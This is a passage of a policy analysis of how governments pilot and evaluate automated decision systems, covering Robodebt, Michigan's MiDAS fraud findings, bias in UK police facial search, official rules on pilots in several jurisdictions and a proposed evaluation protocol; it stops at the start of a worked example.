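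In 2017 the same department gave the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of why the earlier advice no longer applied, and Glenn did not question in his report whether averaging had legal authority. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. In August 2018, outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that the law did not permit the practice. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, and the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

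Adding people to the pilot would not have helped, because nobody in it was checking whether the debts were lawful. The probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, where *s* is the share of failures that checkers recognise. Here *s* was zero, so the probability was zero whether *n* was 2,600 or 2.6 million. A lawyer consulting the Social Security Act could have found the problem from one file in which averaging was the only evidence.

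A larger pilot might still have exposed the flaw by accident, since more debts lead to more appeals and a tribunal can rule on the law. Once the scheme was running nationally, tribunal members did set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, and other recipients had little chance of learning about them because the tribunal did not publish them. Relying on appeals would also have meant charging people unlawful debts until one of them had the confidence to challenge the method and won.

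The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the proposal ministers receive. That would be a better safeguard than a larger sample. But checking the debts against payslips might have stopped Robodebt even without legal advice, because most of them would probably have been wrong.

### Michigan's fraud findings

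Michigan's unemployment agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) with private contractors in 2011. The agency wanted software that would decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to Justia's summary of the federal appeals case *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS was also rule-based. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, the rules led to a finding of fraud, much as failing to respond in Australia led to a debt calculated by averaging.

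Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the findings by how the unemployment agency reached them.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
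|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier partial review had found 93% of the cases it examined to be wrong. The final total was about 44,000 reversals, or 70%, and the state was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). These figures count cases, and some people had several. If the reversals were spread evenly among the 49,910 people involved, roughly 32,000 of them were wrongly accused.

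The agency said that most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. For others, the mistake resembled Robodebt's. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed for.

In its account of the review, the agency described no test of the fraud rules before launch. A very small test could have been enough to reveal errors. If 85% of the computer's findings would not survive a proper review, checking two by hand gives a 98% chance of finding at least one that was wrong. The test would have had to include people who did not return the questionnaire, because the rule that treated silence as fraud would never have applied to claimants who answered.

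The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some false findings, though the cases referred to them may already have been different. Investigators still let through thousands of findings that the agency later reversed. After August 2015 the agency kept MiDAS but required a person to verify each finding of fraud. Government Technology reported, citing agency records, that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year earlier.

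Appeals did not correct the errors quickly. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit described by FOX 17 (2016). The backlog began growing before MiDAS started, so the system was not its only cause.

Evaluators can easily miss this problem in a pilot because delays grow suddenly once appeals exceed the number that judges can hear. If judges can hear 200 cases a week and a pilot adds five to the usual 150, no backlog forms. If the full service adds 100, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After a year, 2,600 people are waiting and a new appeal takes 13 weeks to reach a judge. An evaluator who saw every pilot appeal settled within days would have no sign of this delay, even if the error rate were the same in the pilot and the full service.

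### When the supplier changes the model

The rules in Robodebt and MiDAS stayed the same until someone working for the government changed them. Many newer systems depend on a language model that their supplier doesn't own. A council might buy a summarising tool from a small firm that sends each transcript to a large company's model. The large company can replace the model with a newer version or adjust what it refuses to write, and the small firm can rewrite the instructions it sends with every transcript. The contract may allow these updates without the council's approval, and a social worker may see no change in the tool's name or screens.

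An agency can ask to stay on one version of a model, but suppliers eventually retire old models. The agency then has to accept a replacement or lose the service.

A new version of a model can be better on average and still make a particular service worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Those models are now out of date, and benefits offices don't do this task, but a customer who had tested the March version would have had the wrong error rate for it three months later.

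Even rerunning the pilot's cases after an update may not reveal that the update has made the national service less accurate. Suppose an update cuts the error rate on simple claims from 1% to 0.5% but raises it on complex ones from 10% to 15%. On the pilot's cases, where 5% are complex, the overall error rate falls from 1.45% to about 1.2%. In the national service, where 30% are complex, it rises from 3.7% to 4.85%. The supplier and the pilot team could report an improvement in good faith, but a service handling a million claims a year would make 11,500 more errors annually.

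Essex Police's live facial recognition software recently changed after an evaluation, although the force knew about the update. The force kept its alert threshold at 55 when it resumed using live facial recognition. But an update can change how the software scores the same pair of faces, so a score of 55 may not mean the same thing in the new version.

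## What officials do when an evaluation finds a fault

An evaluation can detect a serious fault without leading to a lasting fix. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software they used to search custody photographs was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that their searches were producing too few leads.

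### How the police came to test the software

UK police forces share information through the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The database gained facial search in 2013 and an upgraded version in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results. Forces run about 25,000 facial searches a month.

Home Office tests in 2022 found that the facial recognition upgrade had increased correct matches sevenfold. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on police chiefs' documents.

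In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned independent testing from the National Physical Laboratory. Police had by then been using facial search for about ten years, and the department was working to increase the number of searches significantly before it had the results. The testing was meant to help police understand and reduce bias, and to inform later investment. The Home Office's summary mentions no result that would have led police to suspend the searches.

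### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Their reference database held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not, so any match in the second set was wrong.

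Like the live systems, this software returns a match only if its score exceeds a threshold. The researchers reported results at five thresholds.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in the database: searches that found them** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **Person not in the database: searches that suggested someone else** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
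| White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned at least one other person. The risk falls on that person, who could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. They will usually belong to the same demographic group as the woman in the picture.

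Only 60 Black women took part, each in about ten searches, so a few women who resemble many others could account for much of the 9.9%. Given the published standard error, the underlying rate could be roughly 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single wrong search. Wilding and Boffey's estimate that the software errs almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women is therefore very rough, though chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide.

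Whom police search for also affects who is wrongly suggested. When the researchers gave each group an equal number of searches at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong suggestions. That share fell to 9% when the searches were reweighted to match police arrests, but Black women accounted for only 1% of those arrests. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong suggestions.

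The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, over 99% of people were found at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If police were using 0.75, the relevant rate for Black women would be 38.5% rather than 9.9%.

None of these rates is a forecast for real searches. The national database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, so it contains many more lookalikes, but the false match rate can't simply be scaled up to match. Only 56% of police searches returned any possible match, true or false, before the NPCC raised the threshold, whereas a 2.7% rate against 180,000 photographs would become 94% against 19 million if every comparison carried the same independent chance of a false match. Real pictures are also often blurred or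 badly lit, which can lower the scores of both right and wrong matches, while the laboratory's volunteers were mostly in focus and facing the camera.

### One threshold for leads and mistakes

A single threshold determines both how many leads the police get and how many of them are wrong. As in live facial recognition, raising it removes false matches to strangers who look similar, but it also removes some correct matches, often those from bad photographs.

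In the laboratory, tightening the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 cut wrong suggestions from 2.7% of searches to 0.2%, and the software still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database. When the police used the stricter setting, however, the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to the NPCC documents. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500.

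The laboratory's rates can't explain such a large fall. Suppose police had been using a threshold of 0.80, and 55% of the people they searched for were in the database. The laboratory's rates would then produce a possible match in 56% of searches, as the police had, but raising the threshold to 0.90 would lower that share only to 51%. Even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, the widest range in the test, would leave about 32% of searches with a possible match.

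Either the real searches had been producing far more false matches than those in the laboratory, or the higher threshold was rejecting many correct matches because the pictures were poor. Two invented cases show why the difference matters. Each covers 1,000 searches and assumes at most one possible match per search.

| | If most lost matches were wrong | If most lost matches were right |
|---|---|---|
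| Possible matches at the old threshold | 560 | 560 |
| Right person | 160 | 500 |
| Wrong person | 400 | 60 |
| Possible matches at the higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| Right person | 138 | 139 |
| Wrong person | 2 | 1 |
| Correct identifications lost | 22 | 361 |

In the first case, the higher threshold spares 398 people a false match and loses 22 correct identifications, so lowering it again would be hard to justify. In the second, it prevents only 59 wrong identifications, and the police lose 361 correct ones, some of which could be of violent offenders or missing people. The chiefs would then have had a strong reason to lower the threshold again and look for better software.

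The forces would have made the same complaint in either case. They told the NPCC that "a once effective tactic" now returned results of limited benefit, and the NPCC recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". A fall in the number of matches doesn't establish that police were identifying fewer offenders.

The police could have quickly estimated how many of the lost matches were correct. The change removed the match from about 10,500 searches a month. Investigators could have rerun a random 300 of these at the old threshold and followed up each match to see whether it was the right person. The estimate would have been accurate to within about six percentage points, at least for cases where the investigation established who was in the picture. Wilding and Boffey's account of the documents includes no such check.

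Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, said that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. His criticism is fair if most of the lost matches were wrong, but if most were right, the police were defending more than their convenience, and victims of crime also had an interest in the outcome.

### The defence that people check every match

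The Home Office's main defence is that trained staff check every match and need other evidence before they act, so the software never decides anything. It points out that these safeguards predate the laboratory's test, and says they reduce the risk that police investigate the wrong person.

The operators' checks almost certainly reduce errors, but the laboratory excluded them from its evaluation, so its results can't show by how much. A later police inspection found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, which is a reason not to assume that the checks catch nearly everything.

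Checking also doesn't remove the disparity unless staff reject a larger share of wrong matches for the groups that get more of them. Suppose operators and investigators together reject 95% of wrong suggestions for every group. At a threshold of 0.80, wrong suggestions would get past them in about 0.5% of searches for Black women who are not in the database and 0.02% of those for Black men. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the rate for Black women would still be about 25 times as high as the rate for Black men.

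According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, because forces had run more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. It is weaker evidence about lesser harms, such as an officer questioning someone at home or work after a false match. Nobody knows how many people this has happened to, and those questioned may never learn that facial recognition was the reason.

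### Fourteen months without publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on December 4, 2025, about 14 months after the NPCC lowered the threshold again. At the usual rate, forces would have run about 350,000 searches in that time.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of relevant research.

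Earlier publication might not have changed the NPCC's decision, but it would have allowed the regulator to ask in 2024 how many of the lost matches were correct, and defence lawyers to ask how police had first identified their clients. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory's 2023 study of the Metropolitan Police's software found that false matches increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, where a significant imbalance between groups also appeared. Anyone who knows that force's threshold can compare it with those figures. The results for the national database are now public, but the same comparison is not possible because the threshold has not been disclosed.

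Sarah Jones, the policing minister at the Home Office, told Parliament in a written answer on December 15, *Police* (2025), that the government had already acted on the findings. It had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police had reissued their training and guidance. These were real steps, but they left the existing software in use.

Updating that software might have been a quicker remedy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version in use was released in 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. A newer version might not have closed the gaps between groups, but the laboratory already had the photographs and the method to test one.

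### The replacement

The laboratory also tested the new algorithm, which comes from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that work reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings where its performance does not differ significantly between groups. The department planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected police to be using the algorithm that year.

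The replacement algorithm has taken longer. On November 4, 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces would be able to roll it out "from next year", so they were still waiting for it more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

The announcement also describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without bias", which goes further than the laboratory's finding of no significant difference at certain settings. The Home Office has said that the police can change the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. If forces complain again about a shortage of leads, the chiefs could lower the new threshold as they did the old one.

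### A standard fixed in advance

In 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, published a test of machine-learning models that used English councils' past records to predict which children's cases would become more serious. The researchers had set a minimum standard before they saw the results, and none of the models met it.

Setting the standard before the test prevents people from choosing whichever measure makes the result look acceptable. In 2023 the police could, for example, have required the software to find at least 95% of people in the database and, for every group, to suggest a wrong person in no more than 1% of searches for people who were not in it. None of the five settings in the laboratory's test meets both conditions. At 0.90 the software finds only 91.9% of people, and at 0.85 the rate of wrong suggestions for Black women is 1.2%. The chiefs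 would have had to reject the software, test settings in between or explain why they were relaxing their own rule.

The exact limit would have mattered, because the setting of 0.85 would have passed with a limit of 2%. The rule would also have needed to specify how to treat a narrow failure, since a rate of 1.2% among 60 women could easily reflect a true rate below 1%. It should have covered real police pictures too, because the results on the laboratory's photographs did not indicate that the number of leads would fall by three-quarters.

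A fixed standard can also lead officials to reject a system that is better than the existing process. If detectives who rely on witnesses suspect the wrong person in 5% of cases, software that does so in 2% would be an improvement even if it failed a 1% limit. A risk model that researchers find disappointing might still do better than an overworked social worker. The standard should therefore include a comparison with existing practice, although that comparison can show that existing practice is unfair, as it did in Amsterdam.

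### Why some findings stopped a system

Four cases with reasonably good records suggest what makes officials more likely to stop.

| | Standard set in advance | Evaluator | When the public learned | Existing use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's social care models | Yes | Research centre | 2020 report | Research only | No model passed |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | No agreed limit on bias | The city | Within months of the pilot | About 1,600 applications | Abandoned |
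| Essex live facial recognition | None published | Two outside research teams | About seven months after the pause | One year | Paused, then resumed with updated software |
| Police National Database | None published | National laboratory | About 15 months after chiefs were told | More than ten years | Threshold raised for about a month |

An outside evaluator makes it harder for an agency to overlook a fault, but the agency usually decides what to do about it. The national laboratory, which had no stake in police searches, found the bias but had no power over the threshold. Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned its model after evaluating it itself.

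Publication may help by making a reversal more embarrassing. If the chiefs had announced in September 2024 that they were raising the threshold to reduce racial bias, they would have had to defend lowering it a month later. Amsterdam told the public it was worried about discrimination, so resuming the pilot without new evidence would have been awkward. But an agency can also act on bad results without public pressure, as Essex Police did when it paused its cameras months before the public heard about it.

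The cases differ most clearly in how much people already depended on the system. Nobody was using the children's models to make decisions, and Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers, who had handled applications before the pilot. Detectives, however, had built facial searches into their investigations over a decade. When the threshold rose, they noticed within weeks that most of their matches had gone. The people whom the software would no longer wrongly suggest did not know about the change, so nobody wrote to the NPCC on their behalf.

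The cases fit this explanation, but they don't prove that dependence kept the police system running. A tool that solves crimes will attract more users and give officials a better reason to keep it despite a fault, so its usefulness could explain both the dependence and the decision to keep it. The faults also differed, since the children's models predicted too poorly to be worth using, while the police software identified people well but made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly when they are known only because someone published or leaked the results.

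The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had also dropped several AI prototypes before they reached full service. They fit the pattern, since few staff or claimants could have come to depend on them. But a department may also abandon a prototype because it costs too much or doesn't work with older computer systems. Unless officials publish what their tests found, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation found a danger to claimants or the project ran out of money.

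## What official rules require of a pilot

Official rules can take some of these choices away from an agency by specifying what it must test, who checks the results and what the public sees. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada all have rules or guidance on government AI. Few of these address pilots specifically, and the American rules mostly exempt pilots.

### The American exemption

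US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

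Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and covers possible discrimination. It also includes comments from a reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system. An official then signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, collect feedback where appropriate, and offer people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

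A pilot is exempt from the practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, when that is possible.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum does not define "limited". An eight-week trial in one office clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a scheme as large as the six-state, six-year Medicare pilot would. The chief AI officer decides, and is also responsible for promoting the agency's AI goals.

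The memorandum gives no reason for the exemption. The exemption fits its general aims of reducing bureaucracy, speeding up adoption and keeping safeguards in proportion to risk, since a short, small trial exposes few people to harm. It also has a practical justification, because an impact assessment has to anticipate real-world outcomes and agencies often learn what those are from a pilot. The exemption ends with the pilot, so an agency must complete the testing and the assessment before scaling a high-impact system.

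This is a good argument for postponing the cost analysis and the final assessment. It is a much weaker one for postponing monitoring, feedback and appeals, because an agency needs these to find out what goes wrong in the pilot. Without them, agencies can have the lightest duty to look for harm during the stage meant to reveal it. Suppose the invented benefits office stopped payments to the 97 honest claimants it had flagged, and 30% of them appealed and won. The office would have about 29 mistakes to study before scaling. If it decided that appeals were impracticable in a three-month pilot, it might find none and begin its impact assessment with no sign of a problem.

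The exemption is also easier to obtain than a waiver, which an agency needs to skip one of the practices for a system in full use. For a waiver, the chief AI officer has to base a written decision on a risk assessment, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. A pilot's certification only has to go into the agency's central record. The pilot may still appear in the agency's annual public inventory of AI uses, but the exemption does not require the agency to publish the pilot's findings.

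Even the full requirements set no minimum number of test cases and no passing score, and the memorandum creates no rights that the public can enforce. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a federal system like Robodebt would fall outside it. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the state's agreements with the companies required physicians to review the first prescriptions.

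It can also be unclear when the duties begin if an agency buys a system instead of building one. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors could struggle to tell when during a purchase they should assess the risks.

### Testing on the public in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows tests of high-risk systems on real people but attaches much stricter conditions. High-risk systems include many police tools and those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, lawmakers wanted to speed up development of such systems but thought the possible consequences for individuals called for guarantees such as informed consent.

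An agency or company can test a system it develops in two ways. One is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where the developer and a public authority agree on a plan to test the system for a limited time. Processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). A sandbox test on existing benefit records is therefore a shadow test. At the end, the authority writes a report, which becomes public only if both sides agree.

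The other way is to test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The developer first submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the plan as covering the test's objectives, methods, monitoring, location, population and duration. The regulator has to approve the plan, although in some countries it counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days. During the test, the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The developer must report any serious incident, and must either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the test.

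The reversibility condition would rule out some harmful trials, but it is harder to meet than it sounds. A benefits office that repays three weeks of missing income can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

*Article 60* limits a test to six months, with one possible six-month extension. This protects people from pilots that continue indefinitely, as Rotterdam's nearly did, but it also limits how much evidence a pilot can gather. Amsterdam's live pilot, for example, could have needed more than a year to determine whether its model treated women worse than men.

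Participants must freely consent before the test, after receiving clear information about its nature and objectives, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may not feel free to refuse. People who do refuse may also differ from those who agree. In the earlier example, a system got 1% of simple claims and 10% of complex ones wrong, and 30% of national claims were complex. If half of the people with complex claims refused and everyone else agreed, the pilot's error rate would be 2.6% instead of 3.7%. An agency can correct for this if it records what kinds of claim the people who refused had.

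The Act makes an exception for law enforcement: police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. Police could use this exception to compare a system's matches with the right answers, but not to run a trial like Western Australia's, which led to arrests. The Act's ban on most police use of live facial recognition in public still applies during testing.

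Developers register each real-world test, but the public can see the entry only if the developer agrees. An outsider may therefore never learn that a test took place.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of the Act's deadlines. The testing rules have applied since August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

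| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Rules for tests in real-world conditions |
| August 2, 2027 | Every member state must have a sandbox, alone or with others |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and policing |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

A city that starts using a welfare model in January 2027 will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030, unless someone significantly changes the model's design after December 2027. For now, the city would face stricter conditions for running a formal test than for putting the model into use, although data protection and equality law would apply to both. From December 2027, a new system will have to meet the full high-risk requirements before use, and these will be stricter than the conditions for a formal test.

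The delay is partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. Until the other standards appear, developers have little official guidance on how accurate a system must be or how to demonstrate its accuracy.

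The amendments also make it easier to compare errors between groups. More organisations, including those that use AI systems without developing them, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. Lawmakers gave the example of a risk-scoring tool for public permits that prevents certain groups from getting services. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the change does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to do so from December 2027.

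### The Treasury guidance and its worked example

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's manual on evaluating policy. Departments are not legally required to follow the guidance.

The advice deals well with many of the problems in earlier pilots. Before launch, departments should measure how well the existing process works and hold a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and suggest why. During the pilot, they should if possible choose at random which staff use the tool or when they get it, and include extra people from small groups. Before scaling, they should explain whether the results are likely to hold in the full service and record which AI model they tested. The advice to randomise and to take measurements beforehand would have helped the Department for Work and Pensions, which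 did neither in its Copilot trial.

But one of the worked examples contains a mistake that a department could easily copy. In this hypothetical, an AI system flags grant applications that may be fraudulent, and officers decide whether to reject them. One group of officers uses the system and another does not, and each group assesses about 20,000 applications. The group with the system rejects 10%, and the other rejects 5%. The same share of rejected applicants appeal in both groups, and the same share win. The guidance concludes that the officers with the system did not reject more legitimate applications.

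That conclusion is wrong, because if rejections double and the same share are overturned on appeal, successful appeals double too. The table adds two invented figures, that 3% of rejected applicants win an appeal and that appeals reveal 30% of wrong rejections.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Overturned on appeal | 30 | 60 |
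| Wrongly rejected | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly rejected | 900 | 1,800 |

The false discovery rate is 10% in both groups, but the officers with the system turn away twice as many legitimate applicants. A department might still find this acceptable, because correct rejections have also doubled. But it can't make that choice if its evaluators report that the system had no downside.

The guidance acknowledges that appeals are only an indirect measure of wrong rejections, and it recommends further checks on flagged applications. Re-examining a random sample of 300 rejected applications from each group would be more informative. If 10% of the rejections were wrong, the estimate of that share for each group would be accurate to within about three and a half percentage points.

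Good advice also has little effect if departments don't evaluate their projects. King (2024), a researcher at the think tank Reform, wrote in *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI* that only nine of the government's 108 most complex and significant projects in 2019 had a full evaluation. King also noted that the government had committed £32 million to nearly 100 AI projects, or less than £350,000 each. An evaluation would have to come out of that sum unless the department funded it separately.

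### Plans for police facial recognition

The British government plans to replace advice on police facial recognition with law, but has not yet done so. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would require rigorous, independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor forces and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the law would cover other public bodies, and that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

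Police chiefs went back to a more biased setting in the national police database after an independent laboratory had measured the bias, so a duty to test would not by itself have prevented that failure. A watchdog with the power to seek an injunction might have prevented it if it had known both the test results and the setting. The announcement does not specify how large a disparity would count as a failure, whether the tests must use the setting that the police use, or whether anyone must publish the results.

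The announcement also relies on a pilot that lacks the comparison Treasury guidance recommends. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, and made 173 arrests. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but the Home Office gives no figure for similar areas without the cameras. If crime in those areas fell by 8%, for example, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of the drop in Croydon. The government is nevertheless spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans before Parliament has passed the new safeguards.

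### Canada's review before launch

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt. Before launching a system, a department must rate its likely impact on a four-level scale, publish that assessment and test for unintended bias. For all but the lowest level, qualified experts must also review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. The department must also monitor the results after launch.

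The directive does not cover test environments, so these duties probably would not apply to a shadow test. A live pilot that decides real applications is hard to call a test environment, so the bias testing and expert review should come before the pilot. In the United States, an agency can wait until the pilot ends to do the equivalent work.

Canada also reportedly uses its budget to enforce evaluation. According to King, a department gets money from the Treasury only if its head of evaluation confirms that the project has strong evidence behind it or a plan to evaluate it. This gives the evaluator influence before the department receives the money. But the head of evaluation works for the department that wants the money, and approving a plan does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out. King wants the UK to make funding depend on publishing evaluations of existing pilots. Such a rule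 would have revealed why the Department for Work and Pensions dropped its prototypes.

### How the rules compare

None of these governments sets a minimum number of cases for a pilot or requires an agency to decide beforehand what error rate would end the pilot. An agency could follow any of the rules in the table with a pilot of 100 cases, which is too few to rule out a rare harm.

| Rules | Minimum sample | Error rates by group | Comparator | Stop rule | Publication |
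|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, high-impact system in full use | No | No, but the assessment covers discrimination | Yes | Must stop if it breaks the rules | Waivers and a list of AI uses |
| US, exempt pilot | No | No | No | No | No duty to publish results |
| EU, real-world test | No | No | No | Must suspend or end after an unresolved serious incident | Only if the developer agrees |
| UK, Treasury guidance | Advised, without a number | Advised | Advised | No | No |
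| UK, planned facial recognition law | Not specified | Bias tests by age, gender and race | Not specified | Watchdog could seek an injunction | Not specified |
| Canada, directive | No | Bias testing, without a set measure | No | No | Impact assessment and expert review |

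## An evaluation protocol that would detect serious failures

An agency can do more than these rules require. The seven steps in the table combine methods that governments, hospitals and statisticians have used separately. No government is known to have tested the whole sequence. Other proposals also lack real-world tests. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), for example, demonstrates its method only on a hypothetical public-sector case and calls for trials in real deployments.

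| Step | Purpose | Output | Condition for moving on | Tried by governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the law and list possible harms with the people affected | Find faults that no sample would reveal | Published legal advice and a list of failure modes | The legal basis is clear and someone is responsible for measuring each serious harm | In part: Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients, and Canada requires expert review |
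| 2. Set limits | Stop officials from choosing a standard after seeing the results | A published tolerable rate for each harm, a comparator and stop rules | Someone outside the project has the power to stop it | Rarely: a British research centre did it for children's social care models |
| 3. Test past and difficult cases | Remove obvious faults cheaply | A list of errors by type of case | No known serious fault remains | Yes: Amsterdam used past cases, and Utah had outsiders attack a system |
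| 4. Run a shadow test | Measure errors on current cases without affecting anyone | Audited error rates for the tool and the existing process | The tool is within the limits | Yes: Amsterdam |
| 5. Run a small live pilot | See how staff and the public respond | Errors caught and missed, complaints and appeals | Staff catch enough errors, and the office has reversed every wrong decision | In part: Utah and the Home Office had every output reviewed |
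| 6. Expand in stages | Find faults that depend on place or workload | A comparison of offices with and without the tool | No stop rule has applied at the current stage | In part: Utah expands in stages but does not randomise |
| 7. Keep auditing | Notice when the tool or its use gets worse | A running count of errors, and a retest after each update | None, because audits last as long as the tool | In part: Utah plans monthly samples |

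In a hypothetical example of the steps, a benefits office decides 400,000 claims a year and wants a tool that recommends paying or refusing each one. The tool recommends refusing 10% of claims, and an officer makes the final decision.

### Before the first test

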